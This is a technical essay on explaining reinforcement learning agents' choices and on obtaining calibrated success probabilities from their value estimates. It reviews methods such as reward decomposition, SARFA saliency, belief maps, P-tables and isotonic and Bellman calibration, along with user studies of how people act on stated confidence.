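Juozapaitis and colleagues found badly wrong value components in a small grid world where they could calculate the exact values. An older method, HRA, trains each component as if its reward were the only one. Directly below a treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold component included gold that it could still fetch if it did not take the treasure, but it never fetched that gold. Their own method, drQ, trains every component on the action that is best overall. They proved that drQ converges to the correct components when the agent can store every value in a table. They also pointed out that the agent must keep exploring,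 because these explanations need accurate values for the actions it does not prefer.

Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that matter for a choice. Researchers usually make them by removing a chess piece or blurring part of the screen, then measuring how the agent's values change. One earlier method measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value, and another the squared change in the state's value. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that both methods highlight a queen that plays no part in the chosen move, because losing a queen lowers the value of every move.

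Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

Let $\Delta p$ be the drop in the chosen action's share when the feature disappears. Let $D$ measure how much the relative shares of the other actions change (it is their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The saliency of the feature is then

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

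SARFA scores a feature highly if removing it weakens the agent's preference for the chosen action without changing its preferences among the other actions. Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% without a saliency map and 72% with SARFA's maps, but only 41% and 25% with maps from the two earlier methods, which were therefore worse than no map.

SARFA's saliency scores don't change if every Q-value rises by the same amount, but they do depend on the scale of the Q-values. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 0 and 0. Without feature A the values would be 0, 1 and −1, and without feature B they would all be 0. SARFA gives A a saliency of 0.46 and B a saliency of 0.39. If we multiply every Q-value by ten, A gets 0.74 and B gets 0.80, so SARFA ranks B as more important than A, although the agent would make the same choices.

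Even correct values do not guarantee a correct explanation. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a one-decision example in which the reward is $100 S_2 + a S_1$ and the agent chooses $a$ between −1 and 1. The best action depends only on the sign of $S_1$, but a method that looks for the largest effect on the Q-value identifies $S_2$ as the most important feature. SARFA would avoid this mistake because $S_2$ changes the values of all actions equally.

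A robot can answer "why not left?" with a contrastive explanation, which compares $Q(s,\text{right})$ with $Q(s,\text{left})$. It can say that right is better if the two values are in the correct order, but to say how much better, it needs the correct difference. That requires an accurate value for the action it rejected, which only a forced-action test would check. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes an alternative that shows what happens after the rejected action instead of stating its value. The researchers first tried choosing which moments to show by the gap in Q-values, but in those moments the agent returned to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two outcomes looked almost identical.

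People sometimes apply a softmax to Q-values and present the resulting shares as percentages. The highest and lowest average values from Space Invaders, 7.15 and 6.85, become 57% and 43% if they are the only two options. Multiplying both values by ten first changes the shares to 95% and 5%. Neither pair gives the chances of success, because the shares must add up to 100%, while two actions could both succeed 90% of the time. If the agent picks its actions at random according to the first pair of shares, 57% is the probability that it will choose the first action.

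The table shows what four kinds of error do to each explanation. For reward decomposition, the changes apply to every component.

| Explanation | Same amount added to all values | All values multiplied by the same number | Uneven stretching that keeps the order | Errors that differ by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action looks best | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Which moments matter most | Survives | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
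| Main reasons by reward type | Survives | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| SARFA's ranking of features | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Size of the difference between two actions | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Softmax percentages | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stated chance of success | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Errors that differ by action, the kind that maximisation bias usually produces, can distort every explanation in the table. The simplest explanations are the least affected, because an error changes which action looks best only if it is larger than the gap between the actions' values.

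### What the agent expected to happen

A listener may also want to know what the agent expected to follow from its choice. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover this from Q-values after training. In their example, an agent can go up or down from the start. Either way, it reaches a state where one move earns 2 and the other earns 1. The start has a value of 2 by either route, so that value cannot show which route the agent expects to take.

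This proof depends on a tie between two equally good policies. Someone who knows the environment and the agent's rule for breaking ties could simulate what the agent will do. But the same ambiguity arises without ties when the outcomes of moves are random. A value of 0.5 may come from a move that always leads to a state worth 0.5, or from one that is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.

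Simulation also shows only what will happen, not what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because it had learned to overestimate its chance of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would not reveal that overestimate.

Their solution is to record the expectation during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a *belief map*, $H(s,a)$, of how often it expects to visit every pair of state and action later on, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the agent updates the map in the same way:

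$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. In the column of three cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, the map for going down from the top ends up with 1 visit to the top cell, 0.9 to the middle and 0.81 to the bottom. The only reward is 1, for stepping down from the bottom cell, so the map implies a value of 0.81, which equals the Q-value.

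Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds after every update:

$$\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} H(s,a)[\bar s,\bar a]\; R(\bar s,\bar a) = Q(s,a).$$

The proof holds even if the Q-values are inaccurate, as long as the map and the Q-values both start at zero and each state-action pair always gives the same reward. If lucky experience has inflated a value, the map has too many expected visits to rewarded states, and a developer can see which states those are.

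The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, whose random starting weights already break the match. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and even to assign blame wrongly. The maps also grow quickly, and a full set for Yau and colleagues' taxi task, which has 500 states and six actions, contains 9 million numbers.

### Faithful to the agent or true of the world

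The blackjack agent's belief map is a good explanation of why it stops early and a poor forecast of the next card. One can defend a robot's percentages in the same way:

1. The agent chose the action because of its Q-value.
2. The explanation reports that Q-value.
3. The explanation is therefore faithful, even if the agent was wrong.

The first premise holds for a DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but not when the agent explores at random. In an actor-critic agent, the critic influenced the actor during training but does not choose the current action. For agents built on language models, the connection has to be measured. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs about its situation and the value of each action, then calculates how much expected value the agent gives up by acting as it does. A large gap would undermine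 the first premise, but a small gap would not establish it, because an action can agree with the estimates without being caused by them.

Even a DQN agent chooses only by the order of its Q-values, so "I rated right above left" fully explains the decision. The 73% in "right has a 73% chance" had no influence on it.

The second premise is doubtful for percentages. Cruz and colleagues note that Q-values have a meaning in terms of rewards but not necessarily in terms of the task. Their introspection formula is meant to supply a meaning in terms of the task, so its output is a claim about the task and may be false. An explanation can correctly report that the agent estimates a 73% chance of success, but the chance is 73% only if the agent succeeds that often in such cases. A listener will probably take "73%" as a forecast, whatever the designer meant.

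Which statement people need depends on what they want to do. A developer looking for faults needs the agent's own estimate, errors included. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA had learned large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties. They traced the problem to the training algorithm, whose adaptive step sizes produced small positive errors that bootstrapping then amplified. A display that replaced these values with corrected ones would have hidden the fault. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) also uses separate values for each reward component to help developers improve agents.

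Someone comparing two actions needs to know which is really better, and by how much if one of them has some other drawback. To decide whether to leave the robot unattended, a person needs to know its real chance of success, so an explanation that accurately reports the agent's estimate doesn't help if the estimate is wrong.

Wording alone may not stop people from confusing the two meanings. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed people household tasks for robots, sometimes with a line giving the success rate that "the robot estimates". They analysed answers from 101 participants, each of whom saw 16 tasks. People were more comfortable with the robot doing the task in their home, and trusted it more to work alone, when the stated rate was higher. One participant said anything below 70% felt unreliable.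 Some were sceptical of estimates and preferred records of past performance, but more said they trusted the estimates.

The estimates were real success rates, so the experiment did not test the effect of inaccurate estimates. People who saw these rates still predicted the outcome correctly only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is rough, because the researchers inferred the predictions from a five-point confidence scale and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

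### What non-experts think of the percentages

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, tested whether people preferred percentages to Q-values. They recruited 228 participants online and excluded those who finished in less than five minutes, which left 183. Each participant saw eight robot actions: two on an island grid, two in the simulated rooms, two with the sorting arm and two with a physical robot. The explanation for each action gave either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random. Participants rated each explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

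| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Participants | Q-value explanations | Probability explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (8–10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts also preferred explanations that compared two actions, rating those that used probabilities 7.88 on average, compared with 7.25 for explanations of a single action. The published significance tests compare each set of ratings with a midpoint of 5, not with ratings of the other type of explanation. The difference among non-experts is large enough that chance is an unlikely cause, but the small difference among the 22 experts is much less certain.

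The study shows that people without technical training find a percentage more useful than a bare Q-value, such as −0.411, with no explanation of the scale. It does not show that the percentages were correct. Participants did not learn how often the robots succeeded, and they made no decisions that a wrong percentage could have harmed. Cruz and colleagues state that they had not yet evaluated trust.

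Some of the explanations were probably not faithful either. In the simulated rooms, the robot says it went right at the start because right had an 89.7% probability of success. The physical robot faces the same task and gives the same figure for right, but 95.8% for left. If both used the same Q-values, as the matching figures suggest, left also had the higher value for the simulated robot, so right's high value cannot explain its choice. The sorting arm likewise says it moved right because this had a 55.1% probability of success, although grabbing an object from the same position had 60.8%. Participants, who could not have noticed the problem from a single percentage, still rated both explanations well above the midpoint on average.

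Studies of language models also suggest that people can find an explanation convincing without judging the answer any better. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Decisions based on wrong percentages

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Participants first chose which of three cities a photo showed, then saw an AI's suggestion with its stated confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

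| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the confidence was off by ten points in either direction, people lost about 40% or more of the benefit. They followed wrong advice more often when the confidence was too high and rejected correct advice more often when it was too low. In the six rooms, where the introspection formula did comparatively well, its estimates typically differed from the counted success rate by about ten points.

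Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The three groups reported similar trust in the AI, so asking people whether they trust it would not have revealed the problem.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration. But they also trusted the AI's suggestions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not significantly improve. A warning that a robot's percentages are too high may therefore lead people to ignore the robot instead of adjusting for the error.

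Other evidence suggests that calibrating probabilities is not enough to make people's decisions follow them closely. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing people rain forecasts and asking how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A separate experiment used loan decisions. Decisions followed the predictions best when the study also corrected for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the standard formula the study used for this tendency, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. To make people act as if the chance were 79%, a system would therefore have to state 90%, which would mislead anyone who took the number literally.

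Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people made better final decisions when the AI advising them overstated its confidence. This can happen when people would otherwise ignore good advice. But the study is a weak argument for having a robot inflate its percentages, because Li and colleagues found that overstated confidence also makes people follow bad advice more often.

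People do not always act on stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered quiz questions with AI partners, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer, and its effect varied with the quality of the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a small effect on how sure people felt. They rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was very high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was lower. A wrong percentage is therefore likely to do the most harm when people have little other information.

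People can learn to correct misleading percentages under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge 50 times whether an AI was right. Participants saw only the AI's stated confidence and got feedback immediately after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%. When the order was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, average accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Listeners may therefore cope better with percentages that are too high or too low than with percentages that rank answers in the wrong order.

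None of these experiments used percentages derived from an agent's Q-values, which listeners would find harder to correct. Li and Steyvers's participants could learn one rule, such as treating 80% as 60%, and apply it every time. A robot that converts discounted Q-values may state the same percentage for a distant but certain success and for an immediate but unlikely one, and practice with the percentage alone would not teach a listener to tell them apart. Practice also would not help listeners correct the percentages for rejected actions, because they never see those actions' outcomes.

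## Ways to obtain a success probability that can be trusted

The introspection formula starts from a number that mixes the chance of success with the delay before it, and no formula can separate the two afterwards. Designers have better options, which differ in what they need and what they guarantee:

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn success as a separate quantity | A signal for success and failure | A second table or network | The right answer in a table, under suitable conditions; nothing with a network |
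| Run the policy and count | A simulator, or a robot that someone can reset | Hundreds of runs per state and action | A known margin of error for that state and policy |
| Recalibrate a finished critic | Fresh data the critic has not trained on | Modest | Correct averages at each level of the estimate |
| Correct the scale during training | Recent or logged returns | Very little | At most a smaller average bias, or a floor |

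### A second table for success

The paper by Cruz and colleagues contains a sounder method than its formula. Alongside the Q-values, the robot keeps a *P-table* with one number for each state and action, and updates it after every step:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \eta\,[\,\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\,].$$

The success flag $\varphi$ is 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 on every other step. The P-values are not discounted, and $a'$ is the action the robot takes next. The robot still chooses its actions using the Q-values, so a designer can keep discounting, penalties and shaping rewards in the Q-values without changing what the P-values mean.

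Suppose the entry for going right is 0.6, and going right takes the robot to a room where its next action has an entry of 0.8. With the paper's learning rate of 0.3, the entry for going right rises to $0.6 + 0.3 \times (0 + 0.8 - 0.6) = 0.66$. If an action with an entry of 0.9 reaches the table, its entry rises to 0.93. If an action with an entry of 0.8 takes the robot off the floor, its entry falls to 0.56. The value after the end of an episode has to stay at 0, because otherwise a success would count twice.

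In the six rooms without slips, the mean squared error between the P-table and the counted success rate was 0.011 to 0.018, depending on the action. The introspection formula had errors below 0.01, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because the count includes failures from early training. In the version with slips, the learned probabilities ended slightly above the count. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the missing discount, but the count has no discount either, so the early failures are a more likely cause.

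For a fixed policy, the P-table converges to the true chances of success if every run ends, the robot keeps trying every action, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. With a constant rate of 0.3, an entry that learns directly from final outcomes is only as precise as an average of about six runs. If the true chance is 0.9, the entry fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.13. A lower rate gives steadier estimates, but they take longer to reflect any improvement in the robot.

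The condition that every run ends matters because if a robot stays in the same room forever, the update compares an entry with itself, so any value is consistent. A time limit solves this, as long as running out of time counts as failure.

### When a network learns the success probability

A robot that sees through a camera needs a network instead of a table, and bootstrapping can then make even a success probability wrong. Suppose a robot starts equally often in two corridors. The first leads to a room from which it always succeeds, and the second to a room from which it always fails. One in ten runs through the second corridor fails before reaching the room. If the two rooms look identical, the network gives both a value of 0.53, the average success rate of the runs that reach them. Bootstrapping then gives the first corridor a value of 0.53 and the second 0.47, although every run through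 the first succeeds and every run through the second fails.

A network trained on final outcomes would give correct estimates for both corridors, because it can tell them apart. At least *maximisation bias* would not directly affect the P-values, because the agent chooses actions by their Q-values and so no training step searches for the highest P-value.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that bootstrapping from 0-or-1 outcomes can recover the exact chance of success. The proof works backwards from the last step and assumes that each regression finds the best possible function of everything the robot has observed, but the paper's network receives only a window of recent images and learns from a limited number of runs. Training also gives failed runs a soft final target instead of 0, and any target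 above 0 pushes predictions above the real success rate. The network's mean squared error on two simulated benchmarks was still 0.06 and 0.04, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for the best competing model.

Whether to bootstrap at all is a practical question. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trains on the outcomes of completed runs because this avoids the instabilities of bootstrapping, and accepts noisier targets in return. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, argue for bootstrapping. They add a small success predictor to finished robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These are the Brier scores of one such predictor on tasks it had not trained on, averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks:

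| Robot policy and setting | Trained on final outcomes | Trained by bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π₀, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Bootstrapping gave a better Brier score in five of the six settings. With OpenVLA and UniVLA in simulation, the bootstrapped predictor was slightly worse at ranking failed runs against successful ones, so its better Brier scores there probably come from better calibration. The two versions also differ in their loss function, which may explain part of the improvement.

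The results for the Franka arm are less impressive than they look. Half of the recorded runs in each task succeeded, so always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. The predictor trained on outcomes scored worse than that, and the bootstrapped one scored only a little better.

These predictors need real outcomes because a policy's confidence in its next movement is a poor guide to whether it will complete the task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves with an empty gripper. If it learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random, it will be unsure whether to open or close it, but this doesn't affect its chance of success.

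### Running the policy and counting

Counting successes over fresh runs from a state does not depend on a critic at all. To get a 95% margin of $\pm m$, one needs about

$$K = \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

runs, where $p$ is the true chance of success:

| Margin | Runs if the true chance is 50% | Runs if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 864 |

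Even an agent that succeeds in all 30 runs may have a true success probability of only 90%. Supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

A fast simulator can complete this many runs in a reasonable time. On a real robot, if each run takes two minutes, including the time to put everything back, 384 runs take almost 13 hours and measure the success probability of only one action in one state. The Franka dataset contains 780 runs over 13 tasks, which would be just enough to measure two states to within five points. Nobody can restore a real kitchen exactly between runs, so the runs measure success across a group of similar states.

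A simulator's states are exact, but its friction and lighting differ from the kitchen's, and the margin of error doesn't include this difference. A thousand more simulated runs would only make the estimate of the success rate in the simulator more precise. Counting successes is therefore most useful for checking an estimate that takes less work, on a sample of states and preferably with some runs on the real robot.

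### Recalibrating with complete runs

If a critic already ranks situations well, recalibrating its predictions may be enough. The designer freezes the critic, collects new runs with known outcomes, and fits a function that maps each prediction to a success rate.

*Platt scaling* converts a Q-value into a success probability by fitting an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(aQ+b)})$, with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. With $a = 4$ and $b = -1$, for example, a Q-value of 0.5 becomes 73%. Fitting only two numbers takes little data. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes a version of this method for robot policies. *VLAConf* (2026) uses it to convert a score of how much a run differs from earlier successes into a success probability, and needs only a small set of successful and failed runs. The curve will be wrong if the true relationship has another shape.

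*Histogram* calibration makes no assumption about the shape. It sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the average outcome in its bin. *Isotonic* calibration also averages over bins, but it chooses them from the data by merging neighbouring bins whenever the one with higher predictions has a lower average outcome. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that isotonic calibration requires no tuning and remains valid even if the true success rate does not always rise with the prediction.

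The ten runs from the section on testing show how it works. The run with a prediction of 0.3 succeeded and the one with 0.8 failed, which is the wrong order, so isotonic calibration merges them and gives both 0.5. The complete result is:

| Original prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Isotonic value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

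The new values are perfectly calibrated on these ten runs, and the Brier score falls from 0.269 to 0.183. But each of the values 0 and 1 is based on a single run, so the designer has to test the corrected critic on new runs.

Isotonic calibration never reverses the order of the critic's predictions. Isotonic calibration would merge all the predictions of the reversed critic in the earlier table, which predicts 0.1 where the true chance is 0.9, into a single value of 0.5. Histogram calibration with four bins would recover the true chances.

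### Recalibrating from single steps

Complete runs may be unavailable, for instance when the logs come from another policy. Iterated Bellman Calibration, the method of van der Laan and Kallus, needs only single transitions:

1. Freeze the critic and take transitions that it has not trained on.
2. For each transition, compute the target: the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, with doubly robust corrections if another policy chose the action.
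3. Fit a function from the critic's original prediction to the average target, using histogram or isotonic calibration.
4. Apply this function to the predictions for the next states as well, recompute the targets, and repeat.

The repetition is necessary because the first targets contain the critic's errors. Suppose every step earns 1 forever and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the true value is 10, but the critic predicts 5 everywhere. The first round gives $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, the second gives 5.95, and after 22 rounds the value is about 9.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, removing the same 90% of the error would take about 230 rounds. Each round takes little compute because it only averages numbers in bins.

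For $B$ bins and $n$ transitions, van der Laan and Kallus prove that the remaining Bellman calibration error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}\log\frac{n}{B}},$$

plus terms for errors in the auxiliary models, for stopping early and for the chance of an unlucky sample. This sampling error does not grow with the length of the task. For isotonic calibration it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data.

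The bins in plain isotonic calibration can change from round to round. If they do, the guarantee for the accuracy of the values no longer applies. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore recommend a hybrid that chooses the bins with one isotonic fit and then keeps them fixed.

In their simulations, recalibration worked best when the critic was informative but had the wrong scale. After the change of rewards described earlier, a correction fitted to a small batch of 100 observations reduced the mean squared error of the values by 37%. On the Hopper benchmark, the results over 20 random divisions of the data were mixed:

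| Correction | Estimated Bellman calibration error | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | −23% | +0.2% |
| Histogram | −14% | +6.4% |

A straight-line correction and plain isotonic calibration could even increase the errors. All the corrections helped when van der Laan and Kallus deliberately undertrained the critic, using 100 training updates instead of 1,000, because a worse critic has more error of scale to correct.

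A correction of this kind targets the discounted return, so even a perfect one would not give a robot's success probability. The distant but certain success and the immediate 12.2% chance would both keep their value of 0.122. Platt scaling or isotonic calibration against real successes does give a success rate, but it assigns both cases the same rate. To separate them, the designer has to give the correction more information, such as the expected number of steps, or train a new estimator.

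As with the critics of language models, recalibration also cannot restore a distinction that the critic has lost. Iterated Bellman Calibration cannot correct errors that the Bellman test fails to detect. The critic with states A, B, X and Y passed that test while mispredicting returns, so the method would leave it unchanged.

### Correcting the scale during training

Adaptively Calibrated Critics, the method of Dorka and colleagues, uses real returns to adjust how cautious the training targets are. Their main version has five critics that each predict a set of possible returns. Before computing a target, the method pools these predictions and drops some of the highest, which lowers the target. A parameter $\beta$ controls how many it keeps:

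$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha \sum_t \big[\,R(s_t,a_t) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big].$$

Here $R$ is the discounted return that followed a recent action, $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the estimates average 0.8 and the returns 0.6, $\beta$ falls and the method drops more of the high predictions, which lowers later estimates. It adjusts $\beta$ roughly every 1,000 steps, using about 5,000 recent state-action pairs, so the noise in single returns affects the targets only slowly.

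The number of dropped predictions settled at very different levels across the six simulated movement tasks and changed during training, so no fixed correction would have suited them all. The agents performed about as well as agents with the best fixed setting for each task. On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, they succeeded more often than Soft Actor-Critic.

The method reduces average bias, which is a weaker goal than calibration because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the sum and leave $\beta$ unchanged. Its estimates are also still discounted returns.

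Cal-QL corrects the opposite error, the very low values of conservative Q-learning (CQL). Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, call a critic calibrated if its average estimate for the learned policy $\pi$ is at least the true value of a reference policy $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; V_\mu(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the data.}$$

The reference policy is usually the one that produced the logs, and its value can be estimated from the logged returns. Cal-QL replaces the $\hat Q(s,a)$ that CQL pushes down with $\max(\hat Q(s,a), V_\mu(s))$, so the penalty stops lowering the estimate once it falls below the reference policy's value, $V_\mu(s)$.

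This helps when an agent trained on logs starts to practise in the real environment. In the earlier example, CQL estimated a true success probability of 0.7 as 0.32. If the agent now tries a poor action and finds that it succeeds with probability 0.4, it abandons its good policy for that action because 0.4 is higher than 0.32. With a reference value of 0.5, Cal-QL would stop the estimate for the good policy from falling far below 0.5, so the agent would not switch to the poor action.

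Across 11 simulated tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during practice, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. The benefit was largest when the logs covered only a narrow range of behaviour. With varied logs, CQL's values were rarely below the reference, and the two methods performed similarly.

None of these results shows that an estimate of 0.5 means success in half of all runs. A critic that predicted certain success everywhere would satisfy Cal-QL's definition of calibration. The definition works for protecting a good policy during practice, but a robot should not use it to justify a percentage chance of success.

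### When a calibration expires

A success estimator is calibrated only for a particular policy, so it can lose its calibration while a robot is still learning. Wu and colleagues regularly retrained their estimator on new runs while their real robots learned. These robots succeeded 8–12% more often than robots trained with a fixed estimator and the same amount of data. This suggests that a fixed estimator becomes less useful as the policy changes, although the experiment did not measure how accurate the estimated probabilities were.

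People can also change the effective policy by intervening. If a person takes over whenever the stated chance of success falls below 70%, later outcomes no longer show what the robot would have achieved alone.

A new environment can make predictions even less accurate. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues took a success predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated tasks and applied it to the real WidowX arm. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. Accuracy can also fall on new tasks in a familiar setting. On the Franka arm, the bootstrapped predictor scored 0.150 on tasks from its training and 0.215 on others.

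There may be no valid calibration for an action the robot has rarely tried. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with any true chance from about 40% to 100%. Pooling the action with others that have the same estimate narrows this range, but assumes that the critic is equally reliable for actions the robot takes and actions it avoids.

### A report for one action

A robot that gives a success probability could attach the evidence for it. In this invented example, a household robot has to reach a table and chooses to go right:

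| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Reaching the table within 30 moves, without help |
| Estimate for going right | 73% |
| Policy | Version 12, with exploration switched off |
| Observed frequency | 136 successes in 200 test runs with an estimate of 70–76% for the chosen action, or 68% |
| 95% interval for that frequency | 61–74% |
| Estimate for going left | 64% |
| Forced-action tests of going left | 6 successes in 9 runs, with a 95% interval of 35–88% |
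| Valid until | The next change to the policy, the building or the task |

Each of the 200 test runs counts once, even if it contained several moments with a similar estimate. The estimate of 73% lies within the interval, so it is consistent with the tests, but 68% is the safer figure to tell a person. The interval describes the average over all 200 cases. The chance of success from this doorway could lie outside it, and only repeated runs from the doorway would show whether it does.

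The robot can tell its owner that it reached the table in about two out of three similar tests. If the owner asks why it did not go left, it can say that it rated going right higher, but nine tests of going left are too few to show that going right was more likely to succeed.
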